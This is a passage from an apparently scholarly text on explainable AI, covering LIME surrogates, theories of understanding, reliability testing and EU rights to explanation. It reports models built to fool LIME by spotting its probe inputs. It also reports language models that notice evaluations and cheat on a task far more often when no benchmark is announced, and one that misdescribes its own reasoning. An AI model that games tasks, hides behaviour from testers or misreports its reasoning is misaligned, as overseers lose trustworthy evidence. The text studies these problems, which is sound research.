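3. *Weight the nearby cases.* The more an invented applicant resembles the real one, the more the result counts. The one with 80,000 euros counts for almost nothing.
4. *Fit a simple model.* The program looks for the straight-line formula that comes closest to the weighted results. In this formula, each missed payment adds 5 percentage points to the risk, and each extra thousand euros of income takes off half a point.

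Let f be the network, g the simple model and w(z) the weight of an invented case z. The program chooses g to minimize the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² while keeping g short. If all the incomes had equal weight, the best line would subtract only about 0.08 points per thousand euros, which is badly wrong for anyone who earns about as much as she does.

A real program uses many more cases and varies several features at once. It deletes words from text and blanks out patches of images. People may therefore get an explanation in terms of words even though the model itself works with long lists of numbers.

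The same three researchers say in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that a simple model may imitate a network well near one case even if no simple model could imitate it everywhere. The applicant needs to know that her surrogate may be accurate only near her current case. According to the surrogate, an income of 47,000 euros would lower her risk to 9.5%, which would get her the loan. But suppose the network's output levels off at 11% for incomes above 44,000 euros. Then no pay rise will get her the loan while she has two missed payments on file.

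### The rationalisation objection

Critics say that a surrogate supplies a plausible story about the network's decision without explaining it. Boris Babic and colleagues called what people get from such stories "ersatz understanding". Part of the objection is that the surrogate and the network compute their answers differently, even when the answers agree. The network passes numbers through layers of units, while the surrogate does one line of arithmetic. Likewise, a journalist who always predicts a minister's decisions correctly may be wrong about the minister's reasons.

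The surrogate also sometimes disagrees with the original. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is unavoidable. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes in a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. Her reason is that if a surrogate always matched the original, nobody would need the original. She would rather people used models they can follow from the start, which she argues are often just as accurate. She may well be right for a bank that works with three numbers, but neural networks have a large advantage in recognising images or translating text.

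The philosopher Will Fleisher grants that surrogates have both faults but denies that these prevent understanding, since the ideal gas law has the same faults and people still learn a good deal about gases from it. He argues that LIME's falsehoods serve the same purposes as good scientific idealisations. The falsehoods make the surrogate short enough to follow. Giving most features a weight of zero marks them as unimportant here, much as the gas law marks the attraction between molecules as unimportant by leaving it out. The falsehoods also keep attention on small changes, which are the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

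One experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* supports him. The researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. They showed some of its results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 12 of them mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students had also seen LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 25 mentioned it. The students learned something true about the classifier from the surrogate, even though the surrogate's arithmetic was nothing like the classifier's.

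So the two faults don't rule out understanding in principle, but it is much less clear that a given surrogate provides any. Physicists have tested the gas law for centuries and know where it fails, whereas LIME produces a new surrogate for every applicant, and usually nobody has tested it. Fleisher says that surrogates must meet the same standards as scientific models, and he concedes that many may not yet. Different methods often identify different features as most important in the same decision.

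Surrogates can also be made to mislead deliberately. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race when they processed real people's data. The classifiers could also detect the artificial cases that LIME generates, and they used a harmless feature to classify those. As a result, LIME's explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. The owners of a bank's network have a motive to mislead people who examine it, a problem physicists don't face when they use simplified models of gases.

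The audiences also differ. A physicist knows that the zero in the gas law is a fiction, whereas an applicant who reads a list of the three things that counted against her will probably think that nothing else did. If Pritchard is right about people who take an idealisation literally, the applicant's understanding is defective even where the list is a good approximation.

### A map of the whole system

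Fleisher defends surrogates for single decisions. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, prefers surrogates that cover the whole model, such as a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of simple questions. He thinks these are the best route to objectual understanding of an opaque system. An explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and he doesn't believe anyone can give one for a deep neural network. But a passenger can understand a subway system from a map that distorts the distances and the course of the tunnels, as long as it shows the right lines, stations and connections. Since Páez regards understanding-why as a local form of objectual understanding, his view implies that the applicant needs a simplified model of the whole system even to understand her own refusal.

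He criticizes methods that provide only functional understanding. He counts LIME among them, because it shows which inputs go with which outputs but not how the network gets from one to the other. He says that settling for this means trusting the system as one trusts an oracle. The patterns in last year's applications may not hold next year, and someone who knows only the patterns can't tell when they will fail. Designers may also be tempted to give users the simple story they like best. When a decision does harm, nobody can determine who is to blame from the system's past accuracy alone.

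The last point is strong, but the contrast with LIME is less sharp than Páez makes it. Engineers usually fit a surrogate tree to the network's outputs, as they do LIME's linear model, without looking inside the network. The tree covers more cases but reveals no more about the mechanism, so a person who relies on it still doesn't learn how the network produces its outputs.

The experiments that Páez cites in his later paper don't settle the matter either. Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the system to give another result, did no better on either task than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules did better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice.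 In another study, heat maps showing which parts of an image had mattered did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images. These results count against explanations of single decisions, but they also suggest that general rules aren't enough.

Páez argues that a good surrogate must fit the original model closely enough, come with a clear statement of its limits, and be comprehensible to the people who will use it. He found that a large survey of methods included no experiment on how long people need to understand a surrogate. For an official who must review forty files in a morning, that time could matter more than how closely the surrogate fits.

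### Ninety-five cases in a hundred

Suppose a lender publishes a surrogate for its model and reports that the two agree on 95 of 100 test applicants. Of these applicants, 90 work full-time and 10 work part-time. All five disagreements concern part-time workers whom the surrogate accepts and the model refuses, so the surrogate is wrong about half of that group.

| | Full-time workers (90) | Part-time workers (10) |
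|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the lender's model | 63 (70%) | 2 (20%) |
| Accepted by the surrogate | 63 (70%) | 7 (70%) |

A full-time worker who wants to know how to qualify can probably rely on the surrogate, since it was right about all the full-time workers. It was right only half the time for part-time workers, so a part-time worker can't rely on it. He might pay off a debt because of what it showed and be refused again.

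The lender's finance director wants to forecast how many loans the company will make. The surrogate predicts 70 and the true figure is 65, which may be close enough for a budget. But if the number of part-time workers rose to 40 among the next 100 applicants, and the surrogate made errors on them at the same rate, the forecast would be 20 loans too high.

For an auditor checking whether the lender treats part-time workers unfairly, the surrogate is worse than nothing. It accepts 70% of both groups, while the model accepts 70% of one and 20% of the other, so the surrogate hides the difference she is looking for. Because most part-time workers in many countries are women, she might also miss a case of sex discrimination.

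In a passage that Páez quotes, Elgin says that a model can be "true enough" if it fails only in "a range of cases we do not care about". The finance director may not care about errors that affect ten part-time workers, but those workers do. Elgin adds that a representation can be true enough for some purposes and not for others. That is the case here, but the 95% figure doesn't show it. The lender could improve the surrogate by adding a question about working hours, but it would first have to find the pattern in the errors, and someone who reads only the average has no reason to look for one.

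### The link between a model and the world

Even a perfect surrogate would only help people understand the lender's model, which might not help them understand why some borrowers default. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that whether a model helps people understand a phenomenon depends less on seeing inside the model than on evidence that links the two. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

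Her examples include a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists have long known that a lesion's appearance can indicate cancer, so there is good evidence that the network detects something relevant, and doctors can learn from it although they can't follow its computation. She contrasts this with a network that classifies photographs of faces by sexual orientation. Its makers offered it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but it might have been responding to grooming or pose. Without evidence to rule that out, the network doesn't help anyone understand sexual orientation, and a full account of its weights wouldn't provide that evidence.

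The bank's original formula has the same problem, even though anyone can read it. It shows the applicant how much a year at the same address counts, but not whether people who move less often are more likely to repay or somebody at the bank merely thought so. To find out, she would need figures on past borrowers.

Fleisher thinks that a well-supported link would still leave some opacity, because the features that a network tracks may be too complicated for people to understand. Sullivan's argument also concerns people who want to learn about the world from a model. A supervisor who has to notice when the network misreads a salary needs to know about the network itself, which she can't learn from evidence about borrowers in general.

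### What researchers can recover from large models

Interpretability researchers try to improve on surrogates fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs by building simplified models of its internal workings. In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published one such method. Its researchers train a "replacement model" that does part of the original model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. They then trace which of these units influenced which others on a given prompt and draw the result as a graph.

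Researchers can test such a graph by intervening in the original model. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. They then replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, and the model answered Sacramento. LIME can't provide this kind of evidence because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

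The method also showed that the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was a rationalisation. The model used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. A language model's account of its reasoning can therefore be less faithful than a surrogate, although it is much easier to read.

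In a small language model with 18 layers, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers add a correction term for each prompt, which restores the right output but does not explain it. They reported getting satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They needed hours to make sense of one graph, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

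Other results show the same conflict between fidelity and simplicity. OpenAI's account of the closing quotation mark is faithful but covers only one small task. inneratom-ai measured the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. An account of all of them would also be faithful, but no person could follow it.

Researchers can recover particular mechanisms from large models and confirm them by experiment. They can't yet produce a simplified account of a whole large model that is both short enough to follow and faithful across the range of its uses. No one could yet comply with a rule that demanded such an account, even if the rule allowed falsehoods that aid understanding.

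### What to write into a rule

A rule that accepts simplified explanations has to name their purpose, because an explanation can work for one purpose and fail for another. The lender's surrogate, for example, was good enough for a budget but useless for an audit. An inspector can work out which errors matter if the stated purpose is "to help refused applicants qualify next time", but not if it is "to ensure transparency".

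The rule must also state how much error it tolerates, and for which groups. A surrogate that agreed with the model in 95% of cases overall could still be wrong about half of the part-time workers. A legislator could instead require agreement in at least 97% of cases within each group that the law protects or that the purpose concerns. Checking this takes a lot of data. If a surrogate is right about all ten part-time workers tested, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 26% (with the usual 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 3%, the lender would need to test about a hundred part-time workers and find no errors.

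Someone other than the lender should measure how often the surrogate agrees with the original model. The checker needs access to the original model and should test both models on real applications as well as invented ones, because Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to behave differently on the two. She should repeat the test whenever the lender retrains the model, since retraining can make the old surrogate wrong. The applicant can't do any of this herself, so the lender should tell her in its letter that the explanation is a simplification, which changes it covers, and who has checked it.

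## Relying on experts and on tested reliability

If someone else checks the explanation in the bank's letter, the applicant depends on what the checker understands. Many people the rules address also depend on other people's understanding. A director who signs for a system relies on what her engineers tell her, and they use software that other people wrote. If experts can pass on their understanding, a rule could require them to brief the director well. Otherwise, it must either require people to study the system themselves or let them rely on the experts without understanding it. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody needs to understand a system that has performed well in enough tests.

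### Whether understanding passes from one person to another

If a passenger asks when the next train arrives and someone who knows says "4:15", the passenger now knows too. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, thought that understanding "is not transmissible in the same sense" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a teacher may tell her students everything she knows about Type II diabetes, and they may still not see how it fits together.

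Linda Zagzebski's explanation is that people can only grasp things first hand. In a passage that Malfatti quotes, she allows only that a good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it. Hills's explanation is different and follows from her view that understanding consists of abilities, which are generally hard to pass on. Nobody learns to swim from a description of swimming, and an applicant who hears why the bank refused her can't necessarily work out her brother's chances.

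Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, replies that both knowledge and understanding are sometimes easy to pass on and sometimes hard. If you arrive late for a meeting and say "traffic", your colleague understands at once why you are late. Zagzebski's point about first-hand grasping does not by itself show that understanding can't be passed on. Nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either, yet people pass on knowledge all the time.

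The colleague understands so much from one word because he already knows how traffic affects a journey. Boyd builds an account on this in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. In one of his examples, Sascha thinks it wrong to eat intelligent creatures but orders cuttlefish. His sister tells him that cuttlefish are really smart, and he then understands why he shouldn't eat them, because her fact fits reasoning he already had. Boyd calls testimony *cooperative* when what the listener already grasps contributes significantly to the new understanding, and *predominantly deferential* when it contributes little. In Boyd's view, the speaker is still a source of the understanding, because a listener who stopped trusting her would lose it.

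If Boyd is right, the same sentence can give one person understanding and another only knowledge. Almost any applicant can understand a refusal from the
 explanation "The system misread your salary as 3,800 euros", because everyone knows why a bank would refuse somebody who earned so little. "Unit 4,012 in the ninth layer was unusually active" would not help the same applicant, because she knows nothing she could connect it to. Burnyeat's pessimism therefore seems justified for a network's internal workings but not for ordinary mistakes. A rule that relies on briefings should also specify what training people need beforehand, because without it they may only be able to repeat what they were told without understanding it.

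Often a person doesn't need to understand and can take the expert's word. Philosophers have most closely examined the cases where this seems wrong. In an example of Paulina Sliwa's that Boyd discusses, Sam sees a child drowning but can't decide whether to ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a friend whose judgement he trusts, the friend tells him to save the child, and he does. There is still something odd about Sam, because he acted on reasons he hadn't grasped and might have to phone again next time. It wouldn't seem odd if he had phoned only to ask the shortest way to the lake.

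An official who approves automated refusals of a welfare benefit may take engineers' word that the software reads payslips correctly, much as she might ask someone the way to the lake. But if she takes their word that a particular family should lose its benefit, she has given away the judgement she was appointed to make. Relying on the engineers about the software can be *warranted deference*, which means relying on someone else's understanding for stated and defensible reasons. Her reasons might be that the engineers have a good record and don't work for the company that sold the software, and her office could write these down for others to check.

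### When no member of a group understands the whole

Some systems have no single expert anyone could defer to. The philosopher John Hardwig raised this problem for knowledge in 1985, using the example of a physics paper by 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something when only other people have the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does.

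The same choice arises for understanding. On the simplest account, a group understands whatever all or most of its members understand. A team of specialists would then understand very little, since each knows a different part. On other accounts, a group's understanding depends on what its members can do together. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how a team of sailors navigated a US Navy ship near land. Some took bearings on landmarks, one wrote them down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. Together they worked out the ship's position every few minutes, though a sailor could do his part well without being able to do the rest.

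We can test a group's understanding by asking it the kind of question that Grimm would ask an individual. Suppose the bank wants to know what would happen if it counted a bill paid three days late as a missed payment. A clerk knows how the records mark late bills, an engineer can run the network on altered records, and the credit manager knows which customers tend to pay late. None of them can answer alone, but they can answer in a week if they talk to each other. If they never talk, the bank has the pieces of the answer only in the way a library would, and it would be odd to say that a library understands lending.

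Dividing the work creates a risk that each person will assume somebody else has checked what falls between their areas. A rule that requires a company to understand its system could therefore require it to name someone responsible for answering questions that involve several departments.

On the ship, somebody understood each step of the navigation, so the team together understood all of it. In a large neural network, nobody understands most of the internal steps, and a bigger team would have the same gaps. Group understanding is a good answer to the objection that a system is too large for one person to understand, but it doesn't help with the parts that no member understands.

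### The case that reliability is enough

Medicine provides the best-known argument for doing without understanding. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) recounts the philosopher Alex John London's point that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. But some treatments backed by a convincing theory harmed people. London concludes that hospitals should choose algorithms the way they should choose drugs, by how well they perform in proper trials rather than by how well anyone can explain them.

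Buijsman objects that an algorithm that makes a diagnosis should be compared to a doctor, not to a drug. A doctor may be unable to say how lithium works, but she can say why she prescribed it to this patient, for example because it has helped others with the same symptoms. Another doctor can then disagree with her. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't refute London's conclusion. Buijsman grants that patients may value a doctor's record of good decisions more than her ability to give reasons for them.

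London's position fits a general theory of knowledge called reliabilism. In its simplest form, the theory says that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows anything about that process. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. They argued that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation whose steps no one can follow, provided that the simulation is reliable. They accept four kinds of grounds for thinking so, which would look roughly like this at the bank:

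- *Verification and validation.* Engineers check that the program does the calculation they intended, and compare its predictions with what borrowers later did.
- *Robustness analysis.* They change assumptions that shouldn't matter, for example by training the network again on a different sample of past borrowers, and see whether its decisions stay the same.
- *A history of successes and failures.* They look at how similar programs have done at other banks and in earlier years.
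- *Expert knowledge.* People who know about lending judge whether the design and the results are sensible.

Computational reliabilism still requires people who understand the tests, even though they don't have to follow the mechanism. An expert who knew nothing about lending couldn't judge whether the results were sensible, and an engineer who knew no statistics might run the wrong checks.

London asks for less than Durán and Formanek do, because he would accept trials of the result. Krishnan would rather aim directly at fairness or safety than at understanding, and she relies on a wider range of outside evidence. She would have an auditor check both the training data and the results for discrimination. If a doctor and an algorithm reach the same diagnosis, a researcher can test which signs the algorithm responds to. Their agreement is more convincing if they used different signs, because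 the two diagnoses then rest on separate evidence.

Buijsman finds this plausible for discrimination but less so for disagreement. Suppose the doctor and the algorithm use the same signs but reach opposite diagnoses. The patient can't work out which diagnosis to believe from a list of those signs. If two doctors disagreed, she could ask each for reasons and compare the answers. Software can flag that she differs from the patients in the training data, but it can't show whether the algorithm has handled the difference sensibly.

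Durán also argues, with Karin Jongsma, that tools for explaining algorithms lead to a regress. A user needs some reason to think that a tool's explanations are correct. If she needs a second tool to check the first, she will need a third to check the second, and so on. This would be a serious problem if every tool were as opaque as the network, but some explanations are easy to check. To confirm that the applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, the bank can change the 2 to a 1 and run the network again.

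Another philosopher, Scott Robbins, thinks that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. He argues that such a person could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. But people can often judge whether a reason is good without being able to write down the rules for a program to follow. A driving instructor knows when a learner has braked for a bad reason, but would struggle to write a program that drives.

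### Skill without an explanation

Someone who has worked with an opaque system for years may know something useful about it that appears in neither an explanation nor a test score. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* offers a way to describe this. In his view, a person has *pragmatic understanding* of something when she has skills that help her achieve her aims with it and is responsible for having them. Skills differ from mere abilities because people learn them for a particular task and can control how they use them. Spotting a tumour on an X-ray is a skill, while ordinary sight is only an ability and doesn't amount to understanding. A radiologist may have this skill without being able to explain her method, much as ecologists in one study Stuart cites often mastered techniques before anyone had spelled out the steps.

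The loan officer could predict the network's decisions from the date on the form, but he had little control over this ability. A colleague might have learned from past mistakes that the network underestimates seasonal workers' earnings. She takes their files out of the pile and reads them herself, and she can teach a new employee to do the same. She has pragmatic understanding of the network, although she knows nothing about its weights.

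Stuart could also say that the people who inspected photographs for particle tracks understood the photographs, even if Strevens is right that they had little grasp of what a proton is.

Stuart developed the account for scientists who use AI as a tool or a collaborator, but it also suits operators, and it sets a modest standard that training can reach. He measures a skill partly by how well it holds up when the surroundings change, and the colleague's might not. If the engineers retrain the network and it starts to overestimate seasonal workers' pay, her habit of approving their loans will do harm until she notices. She also can't tell from her skill how often the network makes a mistake that she has never come across.

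### How many trials a low failure rate takes

A reliabilist has to show that the system is reliable, and this becomes expensive when failures must be rare. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures asks how high *p* could be before her clean record would be a surprise. The usual convention counts a result as surprising if its chance is below 5%, so she solves

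(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/*n* would give 30%, as the shortcut is rough here) |
| 100 | 3% |
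| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tester hasn't shown that it is. If she sees one failure, she needs more trials, about 4.7 million in total, to support the same claim of one in a million.

For many purposes this is no obstacle. A bank that can accept one bad decision in a thousand needs 3,000 good ones, and a large bank might have those within a month. To show a rate of one in a million, a bank with 50,000 applications a year would need 60 years. Its computers could process three million invented applications overnight, but somebody would have to establish the right decision for each one, and for real borrowers it can take years to find out who repays.

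The lower the failure rate that a rule requires, the less a reliabilist can rely on trials alone. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. To show this by flying alone, an aircraft would need to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers therefore also study how the parts can fail and how one failure could lead to another, which requires them to understand the design. A machine-checked proof can establish that software has some property without trials, but someone must first state the property precisely, and few people could do that for "makes good lending decisions".

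### Why the bound lapses

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the bank tests its network on 3,000 files and finds no errors, but the files come from only 100 employers, each with its own style of payslip. If the network reads either all of an employer's payslips correctly or none of them, the bank has in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 3%.

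The trials must also represent the cases in which people will use the system. Suppose the 3,000 files were independent but included nobody with a salary in a foreign currency, and the network misjudges a fifth of such applicants. If the bank then opens a branch near the border and these applicants become 5% of its customers, they alone produce a failure rate of 1%, ten times the bound. The tester's arithmetic was correct, but her bound applied only to last year's customers and last year's network. She has to test again whenever the engineers retrain the network.

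Being tested may itself affect how a language model behaves. The bank's network can't tell a test from a real application, but a language model reads its instructions and files, and these may look like a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor such models are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

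A model can consider this and still do what it would have done anyway, so the figure alone doesn't invalidate a test. Anthropic's own audits offer more relevant evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for the same model, readings of its internal activity linked its treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. Cheema complains that the company says little about how those choices changed, which a tester would need to know to correct her results.

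The few direct comparisons have given different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat by taking a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. If it holds more widely, a tester who announced her test would underestimate the cheating almost fivefold.

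Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite error, with tests making models look less safe than they were. They compared how six models dealt with warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct statement of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

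Neither error gets smaller with more trials. Three million runs of an announced test would show very precisely how a model behaves in announced tests. Testers could instead monitor the system in real use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening too, some faster than they had expected. To judge whether test results will carry over to real use, somebody needs to know what the model is responding to, a modest amount of understanding that a record of successes can't replace.

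### Accuracy, contesting and answering for a decision

When people want only accurate results, a tested record can be all they need. The finance director who forecasts next year's defaults does not need each one explained if the forecasts stay accurate. A hospital that uses software to decide which scans a radiologist should read first can judge it by how many urgent cases it puts near the top. London's warning applies here, because a persuasive explanation might lead the hospital to keep a program that performs worse.

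An applicant who contests her refusal wants evidence about her own case, not just about the network's overall reliability. If 98% of the network's refusals are correct, then 20 of every 1,000 people it refuses should have had the loan. The bank can truthfully tell all 1,000 about this success rate, but that gives the 20 no way to show that their refusals were mistakes.

The manager who must answer for the refusals has a similar problem. She can defend the bank's use of the network with the test results, but if someone asks why the bank refused this particular woman, she can say only that the network is usually right. Buijsman lists contesting decisions and accountability among the purposes that explanations might serve, but he doesn't claim that only explanations could serve them.

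A reliabilist can reply that something else does. An athlete who disputes a drug test asks the laboratory to test a second sample, not to give its reasons. The bank could likewise have a careful clerk decide every disputed case afresh, and could measure how many of the 20 get their loans that way. It could answer for its mistakes by paying for them. In many countries a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless.

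The reliabilist can also point out that people's stated reasons are often poor evidence of why they acted. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. If a clerk's reasons are no better than the shoppers', the applicant seems to lose little when a reliable machine gives her none.

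Much of this reply is right. If the network misread a salary, a second look at the file will probably correct the error, and the applicant may not care why the network made it. But a second look helps only when the two sides agree on what a correct decision would be. She may instead think the bank is unfair to count moving house for a job against her. A clerk who applies the same policy will refuse her again, and so will a second network trained on the same records. Compensation has the same limit, since the bank owes her nothing until somebody shows that the refusal was wrong.

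The stockings experiment also leaves out that people can use the reasons they are given to dispute a decision. When a clerk tells the applicant that her income is too low, he may be wrong about why he turned her down, but he has committed the bank to a claim. She can dispute it by producing a payslip, or by pointing to a neighbour who earns less and got a loan. If the bank cites only a success rate of 98%, it gives her no claim about her own case to dispute.

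## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

European Union law entitles a refused applicant to more than the bank's success rate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits how organisations may use information about people, including how far they may leave decisions to software. The AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain AI systems.

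### What the two laws grant

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer still has at least the right to have a human step in, to give her point of view and "to contest the decision".

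Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to the automated decisions covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This is part of their general right to see what data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, and an explicit right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital doesn't create a right by itself.

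Article 86 of the AI Act is more direct, entitling a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". She has to ask the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

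Article 86 can cover a decision even if a human took part in it. If a clerk reads the network's output and then refuses the loan, the clerk's involvement may take the case out of Article 22 but not Article 86. Since Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, it will probably matter most in cases like this.

### When the rights apply

It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The amendments don't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026.

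However, Article 6(2), which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed her right if they had wanted to. Another amended provision favours the bank. If a system was in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that. (Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030 in any case.) A private lender that started using its network in 2026 and leaves the design alone may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

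The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions for making them. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed signs in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' governments had dropped this restructuring. Their negotiators' draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right. It adds that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it.

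The May draft would also let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they can show that the person is abusing the right, for example by provoking a refusal to claim compensation. The Commission had wanted to count use "for purposes other than the protection of their data" as abuse. That wording could have counted against someone who asks why a bank refused her a loan, because her main purpose is to get the loan.

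The governments settled their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has also agreed on a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That may take a while, because members have tabled many amendments. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them for its *Ranking* of who in Parliament defends privacy. Articles 15 and 22 remain unchanged until the institutions agree.

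### The refused phone contract

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a phone contract for 10 euros a month with a customer, CK. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in credit ratings, had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court and argued that it didn't have to tell her more than it already had, because of a trade secret. It had given her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court decided that CK couldn't understand from this how the company had arrived at her score.

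The company gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless concluded that she had received enough, so CK went to court herself. The court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given CK for each factor
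- the ranges within which different data counted the same

To let her check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

There was good reason to check the explanation. The score CK received showed very good credit standing, but in the actual assessment she was rated unable to afford 10 euros a month. The company seemed to have explained a result that the phone operator never used.

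The Vienna court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". According to the judges, its main purpose is to let people effectively use their rights to state their view and contest the decision, which they can't fully do unless they understand the reasons. The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complicated the system is. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the actual result, if that differed from the one it had reported to CK.

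A company can't meet this duty by handing over "a complex mathematical formula" or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A printout of a neural network's weights plainly fails this test, but the bank's old three-term formula probably passes, since an applicant can work through it with a pencil. The judges said that sending the formula to CK would not amount to an explanation, but they didn't say that nobody should ever see it.

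The Court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This suggestion is one sentence in a long judgment, and it permits the method without requiring it. A difference in wording could matter as much. In the English version of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". A bare list of data would satisfy the judgment's wording but not the press release's, and it would be an odd way to explain the "principles actually applied".

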